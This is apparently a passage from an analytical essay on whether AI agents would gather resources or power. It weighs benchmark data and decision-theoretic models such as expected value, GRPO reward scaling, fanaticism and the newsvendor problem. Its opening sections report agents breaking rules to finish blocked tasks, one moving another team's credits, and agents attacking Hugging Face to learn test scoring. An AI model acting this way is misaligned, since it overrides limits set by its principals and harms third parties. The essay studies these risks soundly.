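When the official procedure worked, agents completed 98.9% of the tasks and nearly always followed it. This fits the premise that a modest request needs only modest resources, because the agents already had enough and the shortcut offered little. When the researchers blocked the procedure, the share of runs in which agents took the shortcut rose by 15.7 percentage points. In more than four out of five runs, agents still did not take it, and most left the task unfinished.

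When a shortcut was permitted, agents also took it much more often if it helped with the task, which suggests that they weren't simply trying whatever tools they found. Telling agents that success was important had no effect. An agent that weighed the value of the task against the downside of breaking a rule should have taken more shortcuts as the value rose. But a sentence in a prompt is a weak way to raise the stakes, so we can't conclude much from this about tasks that really are worth more.

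Google's Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3% of runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. The eight models from other developers averaged 2.2%. All the models faced the same incentives, so the incentives alone can't explain differences this large. Training evidently affects whether an agent responds to them.

In a smaller follow-up, the researchers blocked the official procedure on the three tasks with the highest rates, and the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. The researchers then separately tested a reminder of the policy, a specific rule in the prompt, and a tool for reporting that the agent was stuck. Each reduced the number of runs with the shortcut to 4 of 18. Using the reporting tool counted as completing the task, and 14 of the 18 runs with it ended in an accepted report.

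Not all of these shortcuts are resource acquisition. The budget, the software release and the machine about to shut down accounted for 73 of the 86 cases. Only the budget task clearly involved taking resources from someone else. Overriding maintenance controls is rule-breaking, and keeping a machine running falls somewhere between rule-breaking and resource acquisition. The task with the larger computing quota was one of four that together produced only 13 cases. The 86 cases also include runs in which the shortcut was permitted, so some did not break any rules.

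The published example of agents taking resources is modest. GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was still 500 credits short after reducing the services it was running. It transferred 500 credits from another team and noted that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reached the same point, reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. The example bears on Thorstad's question of how much power agents would seek, because GLM-5.1 broke the rule but took only what the task needed.

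The benchmark can't show what would happen on a larger scale, because the tasks were short, no real users were involved, and the agents had few opportunities to gain anything useful beyond the task. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also caution that we can't infer why a model took an action just because it looks instrumental. In 74 of the 83 cases they could confirm from the transcripts, the agent first tried the official procedure, which looks more like trying to get unstuck than planning to gain power.

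METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a bounded cybersecurity test went far outside its scope and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test was scored. Many of the agents were working on tasks that were unintentionally impossible. The rule-breaking was on a much larger scale than anything in the benchmark. The agents also gained access and information, which are forms of power, but METR links these to passing the test and gives no indication that the agents were building up resources for other goals.

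## Whether rare ambitious requests dominate expected value

An agent could have everything it needs for 999 requests in 1,000 and still do much better on average with a data centre, if the remaining request is valuable enough. A defender of the power-seeking argument can therefore accept that ordinary requests are similar and modest. The reply then depends on the rare requests, and it needs five premises:

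1. Users make ambitious requests with some probability p, which may be small.
2. Fulfilling one of these requests is worth v, which is very large compared with the value of an ordinary request.
3. The agent needs extra resources to get that value, or is much more likely to get it with them.
4. The values of different requests share a common scale, so it makes sense to add them.
5. The agent itself weighs requests by those values.

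If all five are true, extra resources add about pv to the agent's expected value, as in the example of Lean and Stocked. Usage data can help estimate p but provide little evidence about the rest. Someone who accepts that people sometimes ask for cures can still doubt that a data centre would produce one. They can also doubt that the value of a cure can be added to the value of a corrected letter, or that the agent adds them.

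### What the agent gives up

Lean and Stocked differ in whether the agent already has a data centre. An agent that starts in Lean, without one, has to give something up to reach Stocked, such as time it could have spent correcting letters. The value of what it gives up is c, on the scale where a corrected letter is worth 1. If the data centre makes no difference to ordinary requests, getting it is worthwhile only if pv is greater than c.

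Suppose that one request in 1,000 is ambitious and that c is 0.01, or a hundredth of a corrected letter per request.

| Value of an ambitious request (v) | Expected gain (pv) | Does it cover c = 0.01? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | No |
| 10 | 0.01 | Breaks even |
| 1,000 | 1 | Yes, 100 times over |

Only the product of p and v matters, so a tenfold increase in v makes up for a tenfold fall in p. Ambitious requests could be as rare as one in 100,000 and still justify the cost, c, if each was worth more than 1,000 letters. The reply also depends on rare requests only if the data centre improves ordinary results very little. If it improved each ordinary result by 0.01, those improvements alone would almost equal c.

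The philosopher Joe Carlsmith breaks this comparison down in the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He imagines an AI choosing between its best plan that involves taking power without permission and its best plan that doesn't. The choice depends on how much the AI wants the power, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it, how bad it would be to try and fail, and how well it would do without trying. In his example, an employee thinks she has a 50% chance of successfully stealing $10 million from her company. She would have to lie and steal, and if she succeeded she would have to live abroad under a new identity. Her choice depends on how much she likes her present job as well as how much she wants the money.

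A good alternative to seizing power also limits v. Suppose an agent could get 990 of the 1,000 by asking its user to pay for more computing power, as Jarred Sumner and his employer supplied what Claude needed to port Bun. Taking over a data centre would then add only 10, which would just break even with p at 1 in 1,000.

Carlsmith thinks many of the tasks people want AIs to do are too short to give even very capable agents a reason to gather resources on a large scale. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to break into other computers, even if doing so would help. But he also expects people to want help with growing a company over five years or managing a retirement portfolio. These longer tasks are more plausible sources of ambitious requests.

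He also considers an AI so powerful that it could take over the world easily and in many ways. It wouldn't have to worry much about failing, and it could probably find a route that avoided whatever it disliked doing, so c is close to zero and power needs to be only slightly useful to be worth seeking. If c were a millionth of a letter, ambitious requests would be enough to make power worth seeking even if they were worth no more than ordinary ones and made up only 1 in 1,000 requests. Very large values of v matter more for agents that could fail or would have to do things they disliked.

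Caring about people can also make c large. Thorstad distinguishes two ways an agent's values could be bad enough to lead to catastrophe. The agent could give far too little weight to people losing control of their future, or it could value some other goal so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh that loss. He calls the second "rapid swamping", and if the agent cares about people at all, the reply depends on it. An agent that would give up 1,000 letters for a cure may still refuse to disempower humanity to get one. Thorstad doubts that training would produce values this badly mistaken.

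### How much of the value rare requests hold

Real requests would have many different values, not just 1 and v. The Pareto distribution is a common way to model quantities that are occasionally very large. If the least valuable request is worth 1, the share of requests worth more than x is x^(−a), where a is the tail index. Multiplying x by 10 divides this share by 100 when a is 2 but only by 10 when a is 1, so very valuable requests are much more common in the second case.

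To find how much of the total value belongs to the top share q of requests, we first need the value that puts a request in that group, which is q^(−1/a). For any a above 1, the average value above a threshold is the threshold multiplied by a/(a − 1), and the average over all requests is a/(a − 1). Multiplying the group's average by q and dividing by the overall average gives

share of total value = q × q^(−1/a) = q^(1 − 1/a).

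| Tail index (a) | Share held by the top 1% | Share held by the top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.16 | 53% | 39% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 3% |
| 3 | 5% | 1% |

With a tail index of 1.16, a fifth of cases account for four fifths of the total. The top 1% of requests hold more than half the value only if the index is below about 1.18. Anthropic's counts of actions per prompt fall about as fast as a tail with an index of 2.4, but an agent can take hundreds of actions on a task worth very little, so the index for value could be higher or lower.

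The reply can also work if these requests don't hold most of the value. When a is 3, the average request is worth 1.5, of which the top 1% of requests contribute about 0.07. If an agent could fulfil those requests only with a data centre, the gain would be about seven times an acquisition cost of 0.01. But if the data centre improved the results of those requests by only a tenth, the gain would be about 0.007, which is less than the cost.

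The important quantity is therefore the value that extra resources add. Suppose that out of 1,000 requests, 989 are for letters worth 1 each, ten are urgent medical questions worth 1,000 each, and one is a search for a treatment, also worth 1,000. The 11 most valuable requests account for 92% of the total value. An agent needs only a laptop to answer the medical questions, so only the search, which accounts for 8% of the value, could give it a reason to want a data centre. If the data centre raises the chance of finding the treatment from 50% to 60%, it adds 100 in expected value, which is less than 1% of the total.

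Valuable requests that need few resources can even make an agent more cautious. Suppose that trying to acquire the data centre carries a 1% risk that someone switches the agent off before it can do any work. If users ask only for letters and treatments, the attempt is worthwhile only if v exceeds about 10. If one request in 1,000 is also a medical question worth 1,000 that the agent can answer from Lean, the agent would lose about twice as much by being switched off, so v would have to exceed about 20.

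A heavy tail also makes the average hard to measure. When a is 1.16, only about one request in nine million is worth more than a million times the minimum, but these requests account for 11% of all the value. A log of a million requests would probably contain none of them.

If the index is 1 or less, the average is infinite. Turner and colleagues require rewards to have an upper limit, so formal power is undefined here unless someone adds a cap. The result then depends mainly on the cap, so it can't be used to tell whether an agent should stock up. With an index of ½, for example, leaving out requests worth more than a million gives an average of 1,000, while leaving out only those worth more than a trillion gives an average of a million.

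### Comparing a letter with a cure

The value of an ambitious request, v, affects formal power but not what an agent does once it has the request. We therefore can't learn whether v is 1 or 1,000 by watching an agent search for a treatment.

A single agent's choices between requests can reveal v. If it would leave up to 1,000 letters uncorrected to fulfil one request for a treatment, then v is 1,000 for that agent. But if each agent handles only its own user's request, it makes no such choices. Economists have long had the same problem comparing preferences between people. Someone's choices can show that they care twice as much about one difference as another, but not that they care about it more than somebody else does.

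Tarsney puts every agent's values on a scale from 0 to 1. This doesn't affect his results, because he asks what each agent would choose, and rescaling an agent's values doesn't change its choices. Using the same scale to average over requests is a much stronger assumption. If a completely successful letter and a completely successful treatment both score 1, then v is 1 and pv can't be greater than p.

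The table below compares this approach with two others. In this example, the user would pay $2 for a corrected letter and $10,000 for a treatment, and the treatment would be worth $2 million to everyone who benefited from it. As before, p is 1 in 1,000 and c is 0.01.

| Scale | v | pv | Does it cover c? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request graded from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.001 | No |
| What the user would pay | 5,000 | 5 | Yes |
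| Benefit to everyone | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | Yes, if c stays the same |

Grading every request from 0 to 1 treats curing a disease as no more important than correcting a letter. Measuring value by willingness to pay favors people with more money, so a rich user's holiday could count for more than a poor user's treatment. It also leaves out the benefit to other patients unless the user is willing to pay on their behalf.

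Counting the benefit to everyone makes v much larger, but it should also change c. An agent that counts every patient a treatment would help should also count everyone it would harm by taking a data centre, such as patients whose hospital uses the computers. The reply would be inconsistent if it calculated v from everyone's interests but c from only the agent's own losses. Counting everyone's interests gives the strongest case for valuing ambitious requests highly, but it can also give the agent strong reasons not to take resources from other people.

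MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord examine a closely related problem in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. Someone unsure which moral theory is correct might want to weight each theory's judgements by how likely the theory is to be true, but the theories have no common unit. They look for ways to give equally likely theories an "equal say" in decisions, and point out that comparing people's preferences has the same mathematical structure. Comparing users' requests has that structure too.

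One proposal they consider is to give each theory's best and worst options the same two scores, which is like grading every request from 0 to 1. They think doing this separately for each decision is a mistake, mainly because it hides that some decisions matter more than others. They also prove that this approach can produce circular advice.

For example, an agent might be able to prepare for its next user in one of three ways, A, B or C, with three users equally likely to be next. From best to worst, the first user ranks the options A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. If the agent compares the options in pairs and gives each user's favourite in the pair a score of 1, it will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two users to one.

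The agent could instead set the scale once for each user, across everything that person might ever want. One user's treatment could then score 1 and their letter 0.001, so v would be 1,000 for an assistant that serves only that person. But if one user in 1,000 wants a treatment and the others want nothing more important than a letter, the treatment and the others' letters all score 1. The reply can therefore succeed for a personal assistant but fail for a public one that uses the same rule.

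Scoring by the best and worst options has another problem, which MacAskill and colleagues illustrate with an example. A woman is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism that limits how good or bad things can be, and 1% confident in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying. Giving both theories the same maximum and minimum makes the lie as bad as forcing ten billion people to live in agony, so her 1% confidence in the second theory is enough to rule it out. Similarly, a user who considered every misplaced comma the worst possible outcome would have far too much influence on the agent.

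MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer to give theories equal say by equalising the variance of their scores, which measures how widely the scores spread around their average. Applied to requests, this doesn't automatically favour ordinary ones and can help the reply. Suppose that half of an agent's possible plans would produce an acceptable letter, but only one in a million would produce a treatment. If success scores 1 and failure 0, the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is 0.5 for the letter and about 0.001 for the treatment. Dividing the scores by these makes success worth 2 for the letter and about 1,000 for the treatment, so v is about 500 and pv is about 0.5. If only one plan in 10,000 would produce an acceptable letter, v falls to about 10 and stocking up just breaks even.

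It isn't obvious that requests should count equally. MacAskill and colleagues mention the objection that only people can be treated unfairly, so if a decision is unimportant according to a theory, we should represent it that way. By the same reasoning, someone who wants a comma corrected has no complaint if the agent treats a cure as more important. The objection is less convincing if one user's demands are so strong that everyone else's count for almost nothing.

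An agent that isn't sure which scale to use can't simply average them, because the result depends on which value it holds fixed. Suppose it is 90% confident that a treatment is worth the same as a letter and 10% confident that it is worth 1,000 letters. If it fixes the value of the letter at 1, the treatment is worth 100.9 on average, so pv is about ten times c. If it fixes the treatment at 1, the letter is worth either 1 or 0.001, for an average of about 0.9. The treatment is then worth only 1.1 times as much as the letter, and stocking up isn't worthwhile. MacAskill and colleagues find the same effect with two theories that disagree about large populations. Either theory can determine almost every decision, depending on the population size at which we assume they agree.

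In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an online post, a collaborator of the three philosophers wrote that their search for a principled method had "in a certain sense" failed. The collaborator also noted that any method that avoids making everyone worse off is vulnerable to lying, unless one party makes all the decisions. This is a problem for an agent that gives more weight to higher-stakes requests, because its users would have an incentive to exaggerate. In the office tasks with forbidden shortcuts, telling agents that success was critical didn't change how often they broke the rules, so these agents at least didn't simply accept a user's claim about the stakes.

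### A training method that removes the scale

Some methods of training language models remove differences in reward scale between requests. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model answers the same prompt several times, and each answer gets a reward. An answer's score is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

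For example, suppose that one of eight answers succeeds and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the successful answer scores about 2.6 and the others about −0.4. If success earns 1,000, the differences from the average and the standard deviation both become 1,000 times as large, so the scores stay the same. A developer could label a treatment as 1,000 times more valuable than a letter, but the training scores wouldn't reflect that difference.

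*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), a version that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In the same example, the successful answer scores 0.875 if success earns 1 and 875 if it earns 1,000, so the difference in stakes remains. Its purpose is to correct biases in training, not to preserve this difference. Dr. GRPO also removes GRPO's adjustment for answer length, which had reduced the penalty on long wrong answers. In tests on mathematics problems, Dr. GRPO made incorrect answers substantially shorter.

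Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts the model nearly always gets right or wrong, because their rewards vary little. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) works out the weight for prompts with right and wrong answers. If the model succeeds a fraction s of the time, the weight is 1/√(s(1 − s)), compared with a constant 1 for Dr. GRPO. It is 2 when the model succeeds half the time and about 32 when it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. The same formula gave the treatment its high value when we equalised variance, but it applies to large groups of answers. In groups of eight, a model with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 would fail every time in more than 99% of groups, and those groups would contribute nothing to training.

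GRPO's effect is especially important if an agent has to prepare before it learns what the user wants. Suppose a developer runs an agent eight times from the same starting point, and it stocks up in four of the runs. An ordinary request earns 1 if the agent has not stocked up (Lean) and 0.99 if it has (Stocked), because stocking up subtracts 0.01. One request in 1,000 is ambitious and earns about 1,000, but only if the agent has stocked up. The table gives the scores for the two most important outcomes.

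| | GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| **All eight requests are ordinary** | | |
| Each run that stocked up | −1 | −0.005 |
| Each run that did not | +1 | +0.005 |
| **One run that stocked up gets an ambitious request** | | |
| That run | +2.6 | +874 |
| Each of the other seven | −0.4 | −125 |

All eight requests are ordinary in about 99.2% of groups, and only about 0.4% include a run that stocked up and then received an ambitious request. With GRPO, the many small losses have far more effect than the rare success, so the agent learns not to stock up. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which makes the result depend much more on how often stocking up is the better choice than on its average reward. Making the treatment worth a million wouldn't change this, because no run in a group of eight can score more than about 2.6 after the division. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation,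 so the rare success outweighs the losses and the agent learns to stock up.

Both kinds of method remain in use. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) presents Dr. GRPO as a repair to GRPO, while *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) still treats dividing by the standard deviation as the default. In the latter's tests on a small model, Dr. GRPO answered 52.9% and 54.4% of problems correctly in two runs, compared with 52.6% for the default method. A difference this small could easily be chance. MaxRL, another variant it tested, divides by the group's average reward, which also cancels the reward scale. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an alternative called RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others, gives the same scores as Dr. GRPO apart from a constant factor, so it keeps the scale. These sources don't establish which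 method the largest AI companies use for their agents.

Keeping the scale also matters only if the rewards reflect the stakes. If a grader gives every correct answer 1 and every incorrect one 0, a proof of a famous conjecture gets the same reward as a piece of arithmetic, whichever method the developer uses.

An agent may not come to value what its training rewarded, as with the agent that collected keys and ignored the chests. A language model can also learn from its training text that curing a disease matters more than fixing a comma, even if later training gave every request the same weight. GRPO therefore gives some reason to doubt that training teaches agents to weigh requests by their stakes, but it doesn't rule that out.

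### Tiny probabilities of enormous value

The chance that extra resources determine whether an ambitious request succeeds may be much smaller than the chance of receiving such a request. If one request in 1,000 is to find a medical treatment, and having a data centre raises the chance of finding it by one in a million, the combined probability is one in a billion. The treatment would have to be worth more than ten million letters to outweigh a loss of 0.01 of a letter's value from acquiring the data centre.

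An agent that maximises expected value will accept that trade if v is high enough. Philosophers call this attitude fanaticism when it has no limit, so that even the tiniest chance of a prize is better than any guaranteed good if the prize is large enough. Harris, in a summary of a paper defending fanaticism, gives the example of choosing where to donate £1,500. One charity distributes mosquito nets and would probably save a life with the money. The other wants to simulate brains in computers so that valuable lives can continue indefinitely. This is probably physically impossible, but success could be so valuable that donating to the second charity has the higher expected value.

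Many people would choose the nets, but it is hard to find a general rule that supports this choice without strange consequences. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2024) prove that every theory for valuing uncertain prospects has one of three unattractive features. A reckless theory recommends giving up any sure thing for an arbitrarily tiny chance of something enormous. A timid theory permits passing up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Any other theory violates transitivity, which means it can rank a cure above a corrected letter, and the letter above a corrected comma, without ranking the cure above the comma.

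We can see why by starting with a guaranteed corrected letter and improving the offer in small steps. Each step multiplies the prize by ten but cuts the chance of winning it by 0.1% of its current value. Refusing any one step seems timid. But after 10,000 steps, the chance of winning is about 1 in 22,000. If every step is an improvement, and a series of improvements always produces a better offer than the first, then this small chance is better than the guaranteed letter. Further steps can make the chance as small as we like.

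Francis, summarising the paradox, illustrates both extremes with everyday examples. It would be unreasonably timid to stay at home and run out of toilet paper because a car might kill you on the way to the shops, and reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark to pay for a party because your lottery ticket might win tomorrow.

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) argues that fanaticism is more plausible than the alternatives. One reason it gives is that if someone rejects fanaticism, their decisions may have to depend on remote events they can't affect, such as those in ancient Egypt. For example, suppose the value an agent assigns to the total amount of good in the world levels off as that total grows, so that a total of T is worth T/(T + 1,000). The agent can either produce 1 unit of good for certain or take a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing 10,000. If the world contains no other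 good, it should take the sure thing. If people long ago had already produced 10,000 units, it should take the gamble. An AI agent that valued good this way would then need to know how much good people had produced in the past before it could decide whether to seek a data centre.

Philosophers still disagree about how much weight to give this. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, examines Wilkinson's argument and a related one by Beckstead and Thomas. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson defends the argument against objections from Russell and another critic. Tarsney has proposed a middle position, permissivism, which, according to *Summary: Against Anti-Fanaticism*, allows some pairs of options to have no ranking, so that an agent's preferences are neither fanatical nor opposed to fanaticism. If that is right, we couldn't tell from rationality alone whether an agent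 would gamble on a very unlikely cure.

These are also arguments about which options are better, while the reply depends on a prediction about what AI agents will do. Developers might prefer a timid agent, even if its choices looked odd in some philosophical examples, because it would never take resources for a tiny chance of a huge success. Capping rewards has this effect. If no request can be worth more than 1,000 letters and c is 0.01, stocking up can't be worthwhile for probabilities below 1 in 100,000.

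An agent could instead ignore very small probabilities. *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, which describes work by the philosopher Petra Kosonen, notes that this would protect people from Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return. A user could try the same trick on an AI agent by claiming that a request is worth more than everything else in the world.

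However, the result depends on how the agent groups its requests. Suppose it ignores anything with a probability below 1 in 500,000, and each of 1,000 diseases comes up in one request in a million. If the agent considers each disease separately, it prepares for none of them, even though together they make up one request in 1,000, which is well above the threshold. The result also depends on how many requests the agent considers, because a one-in-a-million disease has about a 63% chance of coming up at least once in a million requests.

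## Whether resources are worth gathering before the request is known

Even if ambitious requests are valuable enough to justify a data centre, an agent could wait to get one until it receives such a request. The reply therefore needs a sixth premise, that the agent has to acquire the resources beforehand.

### What an agent loses by waiting

The test pv > c, which compares the expected gain from a data centre with what the agent gives up to get it, assumes that an agent without one can never get one later. If it can, stocking up early only spares it the downside of waiting. Let w stand for that downside, which is the price the agent pays later plus any value the ambitious request loses because the data centre came late. An agent that stocks up early gives up c on every request. An agent that waits gives up w, but only on the fraction p of requests that are ambitious. Stocking up early is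 therefore better only if

pw > c.

If p is 1 in 1,000 and c is 0.01, w has to be greater than 10. The table shows some values of w for an ambitious request worth 1,000 letters.

| If the agent waits | w | pw | Should it stock up early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user supplies a data centre with the request | 0 | 0 | No |
| It gets one at once for the same price | 0.01 | 0.00001 | No |
| Someone else has taken it, with a chance of 1% | 10 | 0.01 | Breaks even |
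| It gets one 100 steps late, with γ at 0.99 | 634 | 0.63 | Yes |
| It can never get one | 1,000 | 1 | Yes |

In the first two rows, waiting would still be better even if the request were worth a million letters. A high v matters only if waiting puts some of that value at risk.

The gap in formal power between Lean and Stocked also shrank when the agent could get from one to the other in one step. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, the states' formal power differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards.

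The simplest reason to gather resources early is that some take a long time to get. Building a data centre can take years, which may be longer than a patient can wait. Renting existing computers may take minutes, so the same request can justify early preparation where a data centre must be built but not where computers can be rented.

Competition for scarce resources has a similar effect. If other agents may buy the last available computers, an agent that waits could find none left or face a higher price. Agents that buy early for fear of a shortage help to cause one, which can lead others to buy early too, as in panic buying.

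An agent also has reason to prepare when its choices can't be undone, though the preparation is often milder. If it deletes a dataset to free up storage, it can't use that dataset for a later request. Keeping the dataset preserves the option without taking anything from anyone.

In other arrangements, the agent has no reason to gather resources in advance. Jarred Sumner's employer supplied the computing power for the Bun port along with the request. Claude Code sometimes stops to ask its user for missing credentials, which takes little time if the user is at the keyboard. An agent that can get permission on demand doesn't need to collect permissions it may never use.

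Asking for resources works less well if the user might refuse. An agent that accepts a refusal as final loses nothing by its own standards, but a likely refusal would give an agent that cares only about completing the task a reason to get the resources before anyone could say no.

The test also changes if the agent gives up letters once for something that lasts, instead of giving up c on every request. Suppose a data centre takes 10 letters to build and the agent expects 1,000 requests. The chance that at least one is ambitious is about 63%, so waiting has a 37% chance of saving all 10 letters. Building early is better if the delay from building late would lose more than about 5.8 letters on the first ambitious request. An agent that expects 10,000 requests will almost certainly need the data centre, so even a very small loss from delay justifies building early. Long-lived agents therefore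 have more reason to prepare, unless they can get what they need without delay.

### Choosing a menu before choosing a meal

The economics paper *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) models this kind of preparation. A person first chooses a set of options and later picks one item from it, as when choosing a restaurant today for tomorrow's dinner.

Suppose you are equally likely to want fish or steak tomorrow, and a meal is worth 1 if it is what you want and 0 otherwise. A restaurant that serves only fish or only steak is worth ½ to you on average, while one that serves both is worth 1. If you knew you would want fish, the restaurant that serves both would be worth no more than the one that serves only fish. If you strictly prefer the larger menu to each of the smaller ones, that suggests you don't yet know what you will want.

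Kreps proved a general version. He considered people who always find a menu at least as good as any part of it, and who may strictly prefer two menus combined to either one alone. Under his conditions, such a person chooses as if uncertain about their future tastes, and the value of a menu M has the form

value of M = sum over tastes s of the highest u(x, s) for any x in M,

where u(x, s) is the value of item x under taste s, already weighted for how much that taste counts. Average optimal value, the quantity that Turner and colleagues correct to get formal power, has the same form. Goals take the place of tastes, and the menu contains every course of events that the agent can bring about from a state.

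Kreps started from choices and inferred uncertainty, while Turner and colleagues start from a distribution of goals and use the same form to calculate how good a state is on average. Kreps's theorem is closer to the reply because his decision maker itself doesn't yet know what it will want. An agent that already knows its request doesn't have this uncertainty, just like the diner who knows they want fish.

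The form also limits what we could learn by watching an agent prepare. Sadowski (2013) points out in *Contingent preference for flexibility* that standard models of this kind can't separate tastes from beliefs about which taste will arise. Since u(x, s) combines the two, someone who saw an agent rent extra computers in advance couldn't tell whether it expected many ambitious requests or a few extremely valuable ones. Sadowski addresses this by letting choices between menus also depend on observable circumstances, so that behaviour can reveal beliefs.

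Having more options isn't always better in practice. Gallow notes that a longer list takes more effort to choose from, so it can be rational to prefer a curated one. Having more options than other people can also cause resentment and competition. Similarly, if an agent gathers computing power without being asked, its owner might restrict it, leaving it with fewer options than before.

### How much the agent expects to learn

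An agent that is uncertain about the next request benefits from flexibility only if it learns something in time to act on it. In *Flexibility and Uncertainty* (Jones and Ostroy, 1984), the value of flexibility depends on how much information a decision maker expects to receive. The more its beliefs are likely to change before it must commit, the more reason it has to start from a flexible position.

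For example, an agent might be asked for a translation in either French or German, with equal probability. Before it learns which, it can prepare for French alone or for both languages. A translation in the requested language is worth 1, and one in the other language is worth 0.

| What the agent learns before it translates | Prepared for French | Prepared for both | Value of flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|
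| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A hint that is right 75% of the time | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Which language the user wants | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The agent starts out equally uncertain in every row. Flexibility is worth more in the lower rows only because the agent expects to learn more.

Narrowly clustered requests reduce this value because the agent can usually predict what the user will want. If 999 users in 1,000 want French, preparing for French alone is worth 0.999 and preparing for both languages is worth 1. Flexibility therefore adds at most 0.001, compared with 0.5 when the languages were equally likely. Clustering matters here because ordinary tasks need different preparations. It made no difference to the comparison of Lean and Stocked, because an agent in Stocked could already do every ordinary task.

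The reply can still succeed with clustered requests if the exception is important enough. If the one German translation in 1,000 requests is worth 1,000, being ready for it adds 1 to the expected value per request.

The value of flexibility may also be a good reason for an agent to delay buying or building anything. Jones and Ostroy's examples of preserving flexibility are holding liquid assets, such as money, and delaying irreversible investments. An agent with a large fund could wait until it knew what the user wanted, then spend the money on computers, laboratory work or a lawyer. If it buys a data centre now, it may be unable to recover the money.

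Expecting more information doesn't always lead to a larger reserve. Salanié and Treich show in *Option Value and Flexibility* that the effect is ambiguous in general, although it is clear in all the classical models. For example, a patient has one of two equally likely diseases, and looking for a treatment for either one takes a whole data centre. A data centre costs 1 and the right treatment is worth 10. If nobody can find out in time which disease it is, two data centres have a net value of 10 − 2 = 8 and one has an expected net value of 5 − 1 = 4, so the agent should get two. If a test will identify the disease before the search begins, one has a net value of 10 − 1 = 9 and two still have a net value of 8, so the agent should get only one.

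### How much to hold

An agent with good reason to prepare still has to decide how much to gather. The standard model of this decision is the newsvendor problem, in which a newspaper seller decides in the morning how many copies to buy, and any copies left over in the evening are worthless. *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor* (Das, Dhara and Natarajan, 2018) studies the case where the seller doesn't know the distribution of demand.

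Each further copy has a definite cost and brings in money only if enough customers come. The seller should keep adding copies until the expected return on the next one is no greater than its cost. If K is the number of copies, this means choosing K so that

chance that demand exceeds K = unit cost ÷ unit shortage loss,

where the shortage loss is what the seller loses by being one copy short. Lean and Stocked is a special case with a single unit, a data centre, for which there is demand with probability p. The agent should get it if p is greater than c/v, which is the condition pv > c.

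Suppose an agent's demand for computing power averages 1 unit per request. Under an exponential distribution, the chance that demand exceeds K units is e^(−K), which falls quickly as K grows. A Pareto distribution with the same average and a tail index of 1.5 has a minimum demand of ⅓ unit, and the chance of exceeding K is (1/(3K))^1.5, which falls much more slowly. Both distributions describe how many units a request can use, not how valuable the request is.

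| Unit cost ÷ shortage loss | Stock with exponential demand | Stock with Pareto demand |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 1/100 | 4.6 | 7.2 |
| 1/1,000 | 6.9 | 33 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 13.8 | 3,333 |

When being a unit short is only ten times as bad as holding an extra unit, the agent should hold less under the heavy-tailed Pareto distribution than under the exponential. Both distributions have the same average, but more of the Pareto average comes from a few enormous demands, so most demands are smaller. Nine in ten are below 1.5 units, compared with 2.3 units for the exponential. The agent should hold the same amount under both distributions when being a unit short is about 35 times as bad as holding an extra one, and more under the Pareto only when shortages are worse than that.

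The stock is finite in every row, even when the tail is so heavy that average demand is infinite, the case in which formal power was undefined without a cap on rewards. With a tail index of ½ and a minimum demand of 1, a ratio of 1/1,000 gives a stock of a million units, which is large but less than everything the agent could get. This result assumes that each missing unit causes the same loss. If the largest requests were also worth far more per unit, the agent would have reason to hold more, and if their value had no limit, the stock might not be finite.

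The ratio depends on what the agent can do after the request arrives. If it can then rent a missing unit at twice the early price, a shortage loses it only that later price, however valuable the request is. The ratio is then ½, and the agent should hold about 0.7 units with exponential demand and 0.5 with Pareto demand, both below the average. If the two prices are equal, the ratio is 1 and an agent facing exponential demand should hold nothing. A ratio of 1/1,000 requires either extremely expensive late resources or a request that fails without the resources and is worth a thousand times their price.

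### When nobody knows the distribution

The calculation assumes that the agent knows how demand is distributed, which is unlikely if the largest requests are too rare to appear in a log. Das and colleagues study a seller who knows only a few facts about demand. For each amount they could stock, the seller works out the lowest expected profit consistent with those facts, then chooses the amount for which it is highest.

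If the seller knows only the mean and standard deviation, a formula that the economist Herbert Scarf published in 1958 gives the best stock. With both equal to 1, as in the exponential example, and with r as the ratio of unit cost to shortage loss, it is

K = 1 + ½ × (1 − 2r)/√(r(1 − r))

when r is below ½, and 0 when r is above ½. At a ratio of 1/10, this gives 2.3, almost the same as for a known exponential distribution. At 1/1,000, it gives 16.8 instead of 6.9. An agent that plans for the worst case should therefore hold much more when shortages are very costly, and nothing at all when a unit costs more than half of what a shortage would lose.

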